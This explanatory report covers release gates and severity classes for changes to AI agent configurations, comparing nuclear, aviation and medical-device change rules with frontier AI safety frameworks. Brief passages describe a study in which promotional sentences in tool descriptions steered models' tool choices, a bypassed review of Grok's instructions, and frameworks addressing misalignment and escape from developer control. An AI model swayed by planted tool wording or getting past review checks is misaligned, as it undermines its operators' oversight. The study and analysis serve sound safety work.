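# Severity classes and release gates for changes to AI systems

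## What is a release gate, and what counts as a change to an AI system?

A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it goes live. Software companies use gates so that their engineers find the faults in a new version of a program before customers use it. AI systems need gates too, but much of their behavior depends on things other than program code. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which let it act as well as answer. It may behave differently from one day to the next because someone edited a paragraph of its instructions or raised a spending limit. The agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves in use: model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, safety filters, logging and approval rules.

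Consider a retailer whose customer-service agent issues refunds of up to $100 alone and asks a human employee about anything larger. The retailer's staff propose five changes:

- (a) a reworded greeting;
- (b) a new version of the underlying model;
- (c) a new tool with which the agent can edit customer records;
- (d) a refund limit of $500 instead of $100;
- (e) a refund limit of $20 instead of $100.

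Four of these need no new program code, and (c) may need only a connection to an existing tool. Raising the limit is a loosening change, which lets the system do more or makes it ask a human less often. Lowering the limit is a tightening change, which does the opposite. Edits (d) and (e) look almost the same on the employee's screen, since each replaces one number with another.

### From proposal to live system

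A release pipeline is the route a change takes from proposal to use, and it starts with a description of the change. agent-axiom's *Change Management for Agent Systems* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook, recommends a short packet for every meaningful change: what is changing and why, how risky it is, which tests cover it, how to undo it, and how far the damage could spread if the team is wrong. The risk entry corresponds to a severity class, a category that sets how much testing and approval a change needs based on the harm it could do. Without such classes, a change to a greeting would go through the same testing and approval as a change that gives the system new power over customer records.

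Engineers next test the proposed version on a set of tasks and compare the results with a baseline, the recorded behaviour and configuration of the current version. They look for regressions, meaning behaviour that was acceptable in the old version but is not in the new one. If the retailer's current model refuses refunds on goods bought elsewhere and the new model grants them, that is a regression, even if the new model writes well. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, counts prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as possible parts of an agent's baseline. A team that had recorded only the code could not restore the earlier behaviour.

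Someone with authority over the system then gives or refuses release approval, which is consent to put the change live. FINOS's *Version Release Approval Gating*, a control written for financial firms, ties each approval to one version, for instance through a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so approval of one build cannot carry over to another. The firm can revoke an approval if a flaw turns up before the rollout is complete.

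The approved change usually goes out by staged rollout, in which a small share of users get it first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, releases its own software this way. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), each team writes down in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how the rollout should proceed and what to do if it fails. A new version reaches employees' traffic first and then growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a measurement indicates failure at any stage, the pipeline automatically restores the old version.

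Reversing a change is more complicated for an AI agent. A team may want to restore the old instructions but keep the new model, or restore the old refund limit but keep the new model and instructions. As agent-axiom points out, a pipeline that bundles all of these into one package makes rollback too imprecise and too slow.

Each gate has three possible outcomes. A block rejects the change, which the retailer would want if the new model grants refunds against policy. A hold delays the change until missing evidence or consent arrives. It makes more sense than a block if half the test results failed to arrive, since nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong. A warning records a finding and lets the change through, which might be enough if replies are slightly longer.

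### How behaviour changes while the code stays the same

Users see little of an agent's configuration. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request. Most of the rest was instructions and tool definitions the agent had added. These additions changed from release to release. For the four agents with public development records, only 48% of the changes examined came with a direct explanation of why the developers had made them.

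The model version is the most obvious part of the configuration, but instructions and default settings also affect quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes Opus 4.7 as noticeably wordier than its predecessor and better on hard problems. To reduce the wordiness, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions in April 2026 that limited final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained of worse results, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after its release. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering. Users found it less intelligent, and the company restored the old default about a month later.

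Instructions can also change what a system will repeat. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, added a line to Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reported. Users spotted the line because xAI lets them see Grok's instructions, and the company removed it. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa after another unauthorised edit. By then xAI had a review process for such edits, and the company said someone had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). A bypass is getting a change or action through without the check that was meant to apply, whether or not the rules allow it.

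A tool's description matters as well as its function, because a model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models pairs of tools that did the same thing. They added a sentence to one description in each pair, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other, and a combination of edits raised the ratio above eleven. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to influence. Still, the retailer should treat the description of the record-editing tool in (c) as part of the change, since its wording can affect how often the agent edits records.

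Permissions determine which files, networks and commands an agent can reach, so adding one entry can give it access to a customer database or remove that access. Memory determines what the agent retains. When a bug in Claude Code began discarding the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Deliberately reducing what an agent retains could cause similar symptoms. A safety filter screens requests or replies, and moving its threshold changes which of them get through. A change to logging may leave the agent's behavior the same but change what anyone can find out about it afterwards. Approval rules determine which actions need a person's approval. A $300 refund needs an employee's approval under the $100 limit but not under (d).

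agent-axiom also counts changes to the documents an agent searches, and to the test sets and grading rules used to decide whether a new version passes.

Testing only the model is not enough, because changes to the software around it can also affect how an AI system behaves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the coding agent software around it, on 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Every change that the researchers linked to a decline in quality had passed all of the project's automated checks. The releases altered both code and configuration, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but it does show that the model's name alone is not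 a sufficient description of the system.

Configuration changes also take effect quickly. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source agent platform on which an edited definition applies to later messages without a restart. The paper argues that prompts, tools, secrets and resource limits should therefore be reviewable, versioned and reversible, like other infrastructure.

### Two outages: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

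Two large failures that did not involve AI agents show what can happen when a company's release gates are less strict for configuration changes than for code changes.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two channels for updating the software. New versions of the program went through automated and manual tests and then a staged rollout, first inside CrowdStrike and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack patterns went out from the cloud as data files, so that the company could react quickly to attackers. The main check on these files before publication was an automatic validator, and they had no staged rollout. Even after the incident, CrowdStrike maintained that such a file "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel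 driver."

On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed the machines that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern introduced that February, which was defined with 21 fields although the program supplied only 20 values. Tests had never exposed the gap because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. So did the four files of this type that CrowdStrike had already sent out without trouble. The July file was the first to require a real comparison with the 21st value. The validator passed it on the assumption that 21 values would be supplied. The program then tried to read a value that did not exist, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). It took until July 29 to bring about 99% of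 the Windows installations back online.

The defect was in the program, which had passed the full set of tests for code. Stricter tests for data might not have found it, but a staged rollout would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike has since introduced one. Each new file now goes to a small group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period between stages. The company also added the missing checks on the number of fields, began testing every new file of this kind, and let customers control when and where they receive the files.

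Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 began with a change that nobody had aimed at the part that failed. One of the company's services uses a machine-learning model to tell human visitors from bots, and the model depends on a file listing the traits it should look at. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine on the network. At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate rows and doubled the size of the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that read the file had a limit of 200 traits, well above the roughly 60 in normal use, and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit.

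Engineers were applying the permissions change gradually, machine by machine, so good and bad files alternated depending on which part of the database had produced them. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the diagnosis harder, and the team at first suspected an attack. Errors began to reach customers at 11:28, and most traffic did not flow normally until 14:30, after engineers had restored an old copy of the file. A gate on the file could have caught the problem by counting rows. Catching it by reviewing only the permissions change would have required engineers to foresee the effect on a file belonging to another service.

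On December 5 a different configuration change, again sent everywhere at once, took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had elaborate gates for software, but it then admitted, "We have not applied that methodology to configuration changes." It said fast changes were useful in many cases but rarely necessary. By May 2026 it had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration gradually, monitors the effect and can automatically reverse the change. A machine that receives a file it cannot read should now keep using the last good one.

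Both failures were obvious because computers crashed and web pages failed to load. But an AI agent with a badly worded instruction usually keeps working. When complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every edit to Claude Code's instructions, and to use a slower rollout for any change that might come at the expense of intelligence.

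### What a gate can find

When configuration changes must pass a release gate, the gate can produce three kinds of findings. A failed behaviour test means that engineers gave the new version a task and it did something unacceptable. A change of authority is a difference in what the system may do, which reviewers can identify by comparing two configurations without running the agent. Ge and colleagues describe AgentRiskBOM, a tool that compares versioned records of an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies. It supports a reviewer's decision but does not enforce it. The third kind of finding is a missing approval, which is a gap in the paperwork. FINOS notes that a version may pass every automated check and still need the signature of a release manager or risk officer.

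The retailer's five changes show how far authority and test results can diverge.

| Proposed change | Effect on authority | What a behaviour test could show |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reworded greeting | None | An unexpected side effect of the new wording |
| (b) New model version | None | Regressions in any task |
| (c) Tool for editing records | Wider | Wrong or needless edits |
| (d) Limit raised to $500 | Wider | Possibly nothing, if the agent handles a $300 refund correctly |
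| (e) Limit lowered to $20 | Narrower | A failure, if an old test expects a $60 refund to go through without a human |

A retailer that relied on behaviour tests alone could approve (d), which exposes five times as much money per refund, and block (e), which exposes less. Any of the five changes may also lack a required signature. The natural outcome is then to hold the change until it is signed, because a missing signature is not evidence that the change is bad. How a gate should treat a change of authority is a matter of policy, and an obvious factor is whether the change increases or reduces that authority.

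### Two meanings of approval

Release approval is consent to put a change live, while run-time approval is a person's consent to a single action before a deployed system takes it. The finance manager who signs off on the $500 limit gives release approval once, but the employee who reviews and approves one customer's $300 claim gives run-time approval, and may do so dozens of times a day.

One piece of software can contain both. Anthropic publishes a sample script for companies whose Claude Code agents release software themselves. The script allows releases to a development environment. For a staging environment, which is a rehearsal copy of the real system, it normally pauses and prompts the person running the session. It refuses a release to the live system unless a release manager has approved a change ticket for that exact version, and it shows a message explaining how to get one. Anthropic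 calls this refusal a block, but in the terms used here it is a hold, because the same release can go ahead once the approved ticket exists.

The script also has to handle sessions that no human is watching. Claude Code treats "ask" as "no" in those sessions because nobody can answer. The retailer could have a similar problem under (e). If no employee works nights, a customer who wants a $50 refund at 2 a.m. must wait until morning, but would have received it immediately under the old limit.

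"Stricter approval" is therefore ambiguous. A manager who asks for it for refunds may want (e), so that employees see more of the individual claims, or may want two signatures instead of one before anyone changes the limit. Lowering the limit changes the agent, while requiring a second signature changes the gate. Both can come up in the same release. If (e) reaches the gate with one signature when the rules require two, the reason to wait is the missing signature, not the agent's stricter run-time rule.

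## How do existing safety rules decide which changes need a new assessment?

A retailer cannot repeat its whole safety assessment every time somebody rewords its AI agent's greeting. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of aircraft and medical devices have long had the same problem, and their regulators have written legal tests to determine which changes a company may make alone and which need a fresh review. AI developers and legislators have more recently written their own tests, mostly for the largest models.

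### Nuclear plants: eight criteria

An American nuclear plant runs under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator's final safety analysis report describes the plant, the possible accidents and the calculations showing that its equipment could handle them. To amend the license, the operator must apply to the NRC and wait for a decision. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 sets out when the operator may change the plant without first obtaining an amendment.

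The current text of the rule appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a page of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule defines a change as anything added, removed or modified that affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how operators control it, or the analysis showing that it will work. Written procedures count too, including the actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes of operators. Rewriting a page of control-room instructions can therefore be a change even if the equipment stays the same.

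The operator may go ahead alone if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in the license and meets none of eight criteria. It needs the NRC's prior approval if the change would:

1. increase the frequency of an already evaluated accident more than minimally;
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction more than minimally;
3. increase the consequences of an already evaluated accident more than minimally;
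4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis rests.

The first six criteria all concern added risk, so a change that only makes the plant safer passes them easily. Criteria 5 and 6 make no allowance for "minimal" added risk.

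*NRC May I?* (Lochbaum, 2014), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, uses repainting a control room to show that the same type of change may or may not need approval. An operator who changes only the color can very likely answer "no" to all eight questions. But if the new paint gives off toxic chemicals at 100°F, a temperature the room might reach during an accident, the operator may need approval under criterion 4 or 6. A rule that sorted changes by type of work, with painting in the lowest class, would miss this hazard.

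Criterion 8 limits how an operator can change the methods used in safety analysis. Lochbaum writes that if a complex computer analysis showed that a safety pump must deliver 5,000 gallons a minute, the operator cannot use an abacus to conclude that 400 is enough and then install a smaller pump. The operator may alter part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that purpose. NRC staff explained in 1997 that a valid comparison uses the same method for the plant before and after the change. Likewise, if a team replaces a model and the grading rules for its tests in one release and the score rises, the team cannot tell whether the model improved or the grading became easier.

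The rule gives no number for "minimal." Its present wording dates from 1999, after operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, asked the NRC's commissioners to seek public comment on guidance, some of it covering areas where industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected. Later draft guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, treats a rise in radiation dose as more than minimal if it exceeds 10% of the remaining margin to the regulatory limit (NEI (2011)). A change can exceed this threshold even if the dose stays within the NRC's guideline for the accident in question.

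The nuclear plant's operator first judges whether a change needs a license amendment. According to eCFR, if it decides a change doesn't need one, it must record why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends and records of changes to procedures for five years. NRC inspectors then audit a sample.

Lochbaum reported that inspectors checked less than 1% of the evaluations and still found dozens of violations in the years before 2014. He suggested that for each violation found, there might be 99 more in the unchecked evaluations. That would follow only if the inspectors had chosen their sample at random. He also doesn't say how many evaluations they checked, so an error rate can't be calculated from his figures. The violations show that experienced operators sometimes got the answer wrong. Lochbaum wanted the NRC to consider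 abolishing the shortcut if operators' evaluations did not improve.

The NRC is instead moving toward more flexibility. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes two amendments to the rule that the agency proposed in July 2026. One would let operators use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase under criterion 1 or 2 is minimal. This method estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC would need to have accepted the operator's risk model in an earlier application, and the change would have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of backup protection.

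The other amendment, to criterion 8, would let an operator adopt new methods of calculation without asking each time, provided the NRC had approved its program for checking them. The program would have to establish that the software works correctly, that its predictions match reality and how large the errors might be. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from replacing old methods with more accurate ones, because the switch requires a license amendment. It adds that operators of new types of reactor, which begin with little operating data, could refine their methods as data arrived. Still, it rejects a single program for every reactor and method, because the physics and the uncertainties differ too much.

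Comments on the proposal closed on August 31, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order behind the proposal. The proposal was therefore not yet final, and the eight criteria were still law.

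### Aircraft: minor, major and significant changes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under 14 CFR 21.93, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to the design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Replacing a cup holder with one of the same weight and material would be minor, while fitting a heavier and more powerful engine would be major because it changes the aircraft's balance and how it flies.

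The classification determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce and when. For a minor change, the manufacturer may obtain approval by a method the FAA accepts before sending the agency any supporting data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements, explain how it showed this, and certify that it has complied.

The certificate holder classifies its own change, and certain applicants may also approve their own minor changes, according to an FAA document. This has led to disputes about the boundary between minor and major changes. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reported that when the FAA drafted advice on classification in 2009, a trade association of parts makers objected that the draft increased uncertainty instead of resolving it. The association also feared that the FAA would require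 a supplemental type certificate, a separate approval for a modified design, for too many changes.

A further test determines which edition of the safety requirements applies. Aircraft designs stay in production for decades while the requirements get stricter. A manufacturer that makes a significant change must generally bring the affected areas up to the current requirements, but it may use earlier ones for other changes. Under the rules in eCFR, a change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA decides whether a change is significant, and it can excuse the manufacturer from a newer requirement that would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

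The test about assumptions is useful for AI agents. Suppose the retailer accepted its refund agent partly because an employee would see every refund above $100. Raising the limit to $500 removes that protection for refunds between $100 and $500, even though the model and code have not changed.

Aviation rules also cover some harms separately from airworthiness. For most aircraft, a voluntary change that may increase noise is classified as an "acoustical change" as well as minor or major, and similar categories exist for emissions and fuel efficiency. A change with no appreciable effect on airworthiness can therefore still need a noise assessment.

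### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Many medical devices reach the American market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. This requirement is awkward for machine-learning software, because its maker may want to retrain it on new data several times a year.

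In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release modifications that follow it without another submission.

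For software that monitors hospital patients and alerts staff when one deteriorates, the plan might permit retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the new version still detects at least 95% of real emergencies in a specified test. A version that raises fewer false alarms and detects 96% of emergencies falls within the plan, but one that detects 93% does not, however few false alarms it raises. A version that predicts deterioration hours ahead also falls outside the plan, which covers only better detection of emergencies that are already happening.

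The FDA judges the plan, and the manufacturer then judges whether each release fits it. Because the limits precede the test results, the manufacturer has less room to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. The NRC's proposal for calculation methods has a similar structure, although the NRC cites as its precedent FDA guidance on the credibility of simulation models rather than these plans.

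A retailer could write a plan of this kind for its agent and accept in advance any new model version that passes a fixed set of refund tests, as long as the tools and the refund limit stay the same. The plan would not help with unforeseen changes. It would also work only if the tests covered what a new model might do differently, which is harder to specify for a general-purpose language model than for an alarm with one function.

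### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The largest AI developers have published frameworks for reassessing their own models. These frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. They don't cover changes like a new refund limit at a retailer, but the developers also have to decide which changes invalidate an earlier assessment.

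Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It does not publish one with each model. Two events require an extra analysis of a single model between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model to the public that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public.
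- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Misalignment here means that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. A new flagship model that completed research projects its predecessors could not would probably require an analysis, but a cheaper model that was weaker than the existing flagship in every respect would not.

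The public test depends on capability, while the internal test depends on risk. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when employees begin using the model, so a slow determination also delays publication.

Neither test covers a change to the safeguards around an existing model, such as relaxing a safety filter. A separate provision applies to these changes. In it, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report, so the public might learn of a looser filter months after the change. The company also says it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

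Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors' risks. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not review the substance of its decisions.

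For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses a test closer to the aviation rule on assumptions. OpenAI will assess systemic risk and update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined." The framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Connecting an unchanged model to a product that gives it far wider access could therefore require an update, but training that only improves the formatting of its answers should not.

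When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Specific conditions would make "materially undermined" much less open to interpretation, but the published framework does not list them for particular models. OpenAI treats a single capability test as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may later reveal more capability. An assessment can therefore become outdated even if the model has not changed.

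Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice. When it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed, it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to help decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. OpenAI does not commit to running them.

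OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside this document. The April 2025 version, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. For example, it covers letting customers train the model further if the earlier safety reports would then no longer reasonably apply.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. For example, a version that is much better at finding software vulnerabilities would need one, but a faster version with the same abilities would not.

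### The EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification." The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The provider of the screening software would not need a new assessment for scheduled retraining within documented limits, but would need one to adapt the software to decide whom to dismiss.

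Under the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most high-risk uses. Another company that substantially modifies the system takes over the provider's duties. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

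Different provisions cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. These provisions have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers may follow the voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI's phrase "materially undermined" comes from the Code, which lists access to additional tools among the changes that may require an updated report. On that reading, a developer may need a new assessment after connecting new tools to a model, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

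Appendix 2.2 of the Code provides lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer compares how each model could cause harm, their scores on relevant benchmarks, and any known differences in design or safeguards that might add risk. A smaller model with no higher scores could qualify if it had the same safeguards, but probably not if they were weaker. The Commission can question the developer's comparison.

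California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law does not say how much modification is substantial, but it requires the largest developers to explain in a published framework how they decide. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

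OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document. The framework describes the kinds of change that matter but sets no numerical threshold for when a change is material.

### Size, added risk or departure from a plan

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Who makes the first judgment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Added risk, or a departure from an approved method | Plant operator; NRC inspectors audit a sample | In force; amendments proposed in July 2026 |
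| 14 CFR 21.93 | Any appreciable effect on airworthiness | Certificate holder | In force |
| FDA change control plans | Departure from the approved plan | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has reviewed | In force |
| Anthropic's policy | Significantly greater capability (public models) or risk (internal models) | Anthropic | Company commitment; version 3.4 in effect since July 2026 |
| OpenAI's framework | A materially weaker basis for accepting the risk | OpenAI | Company document, written to meet EU and California law |
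| EU Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Provider | Original start August 2026; delay proposed |
| EU Code of Practice | A materially weaker justification for accepting the risk | Developer; the Commission can question it | Voluntary; underlying duties in force |
| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Developer, under criteria it publishes | In force |

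These triggers would give different results for the retailer. A capability test would flag the new model version but not the higher refund limit, since an agent that can approve a $90 refund is technically able to approve a $490 one. An added-risk test would flag the higher limit and the tool for editing customer records, but it would flag the new model only if somebody had first checked how it behaves. Under a plan approved in advance, the result would depend on what the retailer had thought to include.

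Risk is the most relevant measure, but assessing it takes work before anyone knows whether a full assessment is necessary. Size is easier to check but can mislead in both directions, as the control-room paint shows. A plan requires most of the work earlier. The nuclear rule and the EU Act each combine two approaches, so a dangerous change is less likely to escape a new assessment just because it is small or familiar.

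Under most of the rules, the organization that wants a change first decides whether the change needs a review. Otherwise, regulators would have to examine every change, however trivial. The rules differ more in what happens after that decision.

### Small changes that add up

Several changes can each fall below the threshold for a new assessment and still add up to a large change. Whether a rule then requires a new assessment depends on the baseline it compares each change with.

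According to eCFR, a nuclear operator compares each new change with a safety analysis that already includes earlier changes, even if the printed report has not been updated. This keeps the comparison accurate, but it also means that each minimal increase starts from the last one. Under the 10% formula in NEI's draft, the permitted step shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, so repeated steps can come close to the limit but never reach it. If ten successive changes each used their full allowance, they would use up more than 60% of the original margin. Other limits, such as the NRC's guideline doses, could stop the series sooner.

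When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it considers the change together with all previous relevant design changes. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the current safety requirements by splitting a large redesign into small applications.

Anthropic compares each new public model with all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It counts a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, as a public analysis. If every release has a system card that covers these risks, the baseline moves forward each time. Small advances may then never add up to a release that is significantly more capable than the last analyzed model, as they would if Anthropic analyzed only occasional models. The regular Risk Reports partly compensate for this, since they are due even when no single model has triggered an analysis. OpenAI's six-monthly decision serves a similar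 purpose.

Five increases of $80 would take the retailer's refund limit from $100 to $500. A gate that compared each new limit only with the previous one might classify all five increases as small.

### Vague words and fixed thresholds

Critics of the company frameworks can point out that words like "significantly" and "materially" let developers judge their own changes. A developer that has announced a launch date has an interest in finding that its new model is not significantly more capable than the old one. Outsiders may lack the test results needed to dispute that finding. SB 53 exposes the developer's criteria to public criticism but still lets the developer write them.

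The usual objection to fixed thresholds is that they age quickly, and Anthropic's history provides some evidence for this. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months and a sixfold buffer, which was meant to ensure that tests would give warning well before further growth in training gave a model a dangerous capability. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that, in one domain, they were not designed to establish the buffer. With its existing techniques, it could not confidently predict how capabilities would grow over such a range.

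The company then switched to requiring a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, or six months of accumulated improvements. It explained that the three-month schedule had made teams favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Version 3.4 no longer uses the fourfold trigger.

More recently, Anthropic also had difficulty defining a precise threshold, in this case for when AI dramatically accelerates AI research. It chose a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, as much as in two normal years. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the threshold again to settle how it applies if AI speeds up research while other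 factors slow it down. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

This history only partly supports the reply. The sixfold buffer is good evidence for it, because the science needed to measure the buffer did not exist, so nobody could use the number. The three-day delay is weaker evidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and said the extra time had improved the tests, which may well be true. But it could report a lapse only because the deadline was exact, and a promise to test "regularly" would have set no deadline to miss. Vague wording also doesn't remove the problem of measurement, since somebody must still find out how capable the new model is before deciding whether the difference is significant.

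Experience with the nuclear rule suggests that vagueness is tolerable under certain conditions. "More than a minimal increase" is no more exact than "significantly more capable," yet American plants have worked with it since 1999. The industry has since proposed figures for it, and the NRC now wants to let operators use risk calculations. An operator that decides a change does not need approval must justify that decision in writing, keep the record and report a summary to a regulator with the power to inspect.

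The company frameworks are weaker on this point. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis once it determines that a model meets one of its tests, but the provision does not require it to publish its reasons when it determines that a model meets none. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether a report needs updating, but not to explaining a decision to leave the report unchanged. By contrast, Lochbaum could complain about dozens of violations because plant operators had written down why they thought each change was safe, and inspectors could read their reasons and find the errors.

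## How can changes to an AI agent's configuration be put into severity classes?

A nuclear plant operator can answer the NRC's eight questions because it has a detailed description of the plant to compare each change with. A retailer that wants to classify changes to its refund agent also needs a complete record to start from. It can then follow five steps:

1. Record the agent's configuration as typed fields.
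2. Compare the proposed version with the baseline, field by field.
3. Mark each difference as tightening, loosening or unclear.
4. Rate each difference by how far harm could reach, whether the retailer could reverse it, and how soon anyone would notice.
5. Give the whole change the class of its highest-rated difference.

The steps combine parts of several published schemes, each of which covers only some of them.

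### Recording and comparing configurations

A typed field holds one kind of value, such as a dollar amount, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. If the retailer records its refund limit as the number 100, a program can detect that a change to 500 raises it. The program cannot make the same comparison for an instruction such as "be careful with large refunds." For free text, the record can hold a hash, a short code computed from the text. A different hash shows that the wording has changed, but not what effect the new wording will have.

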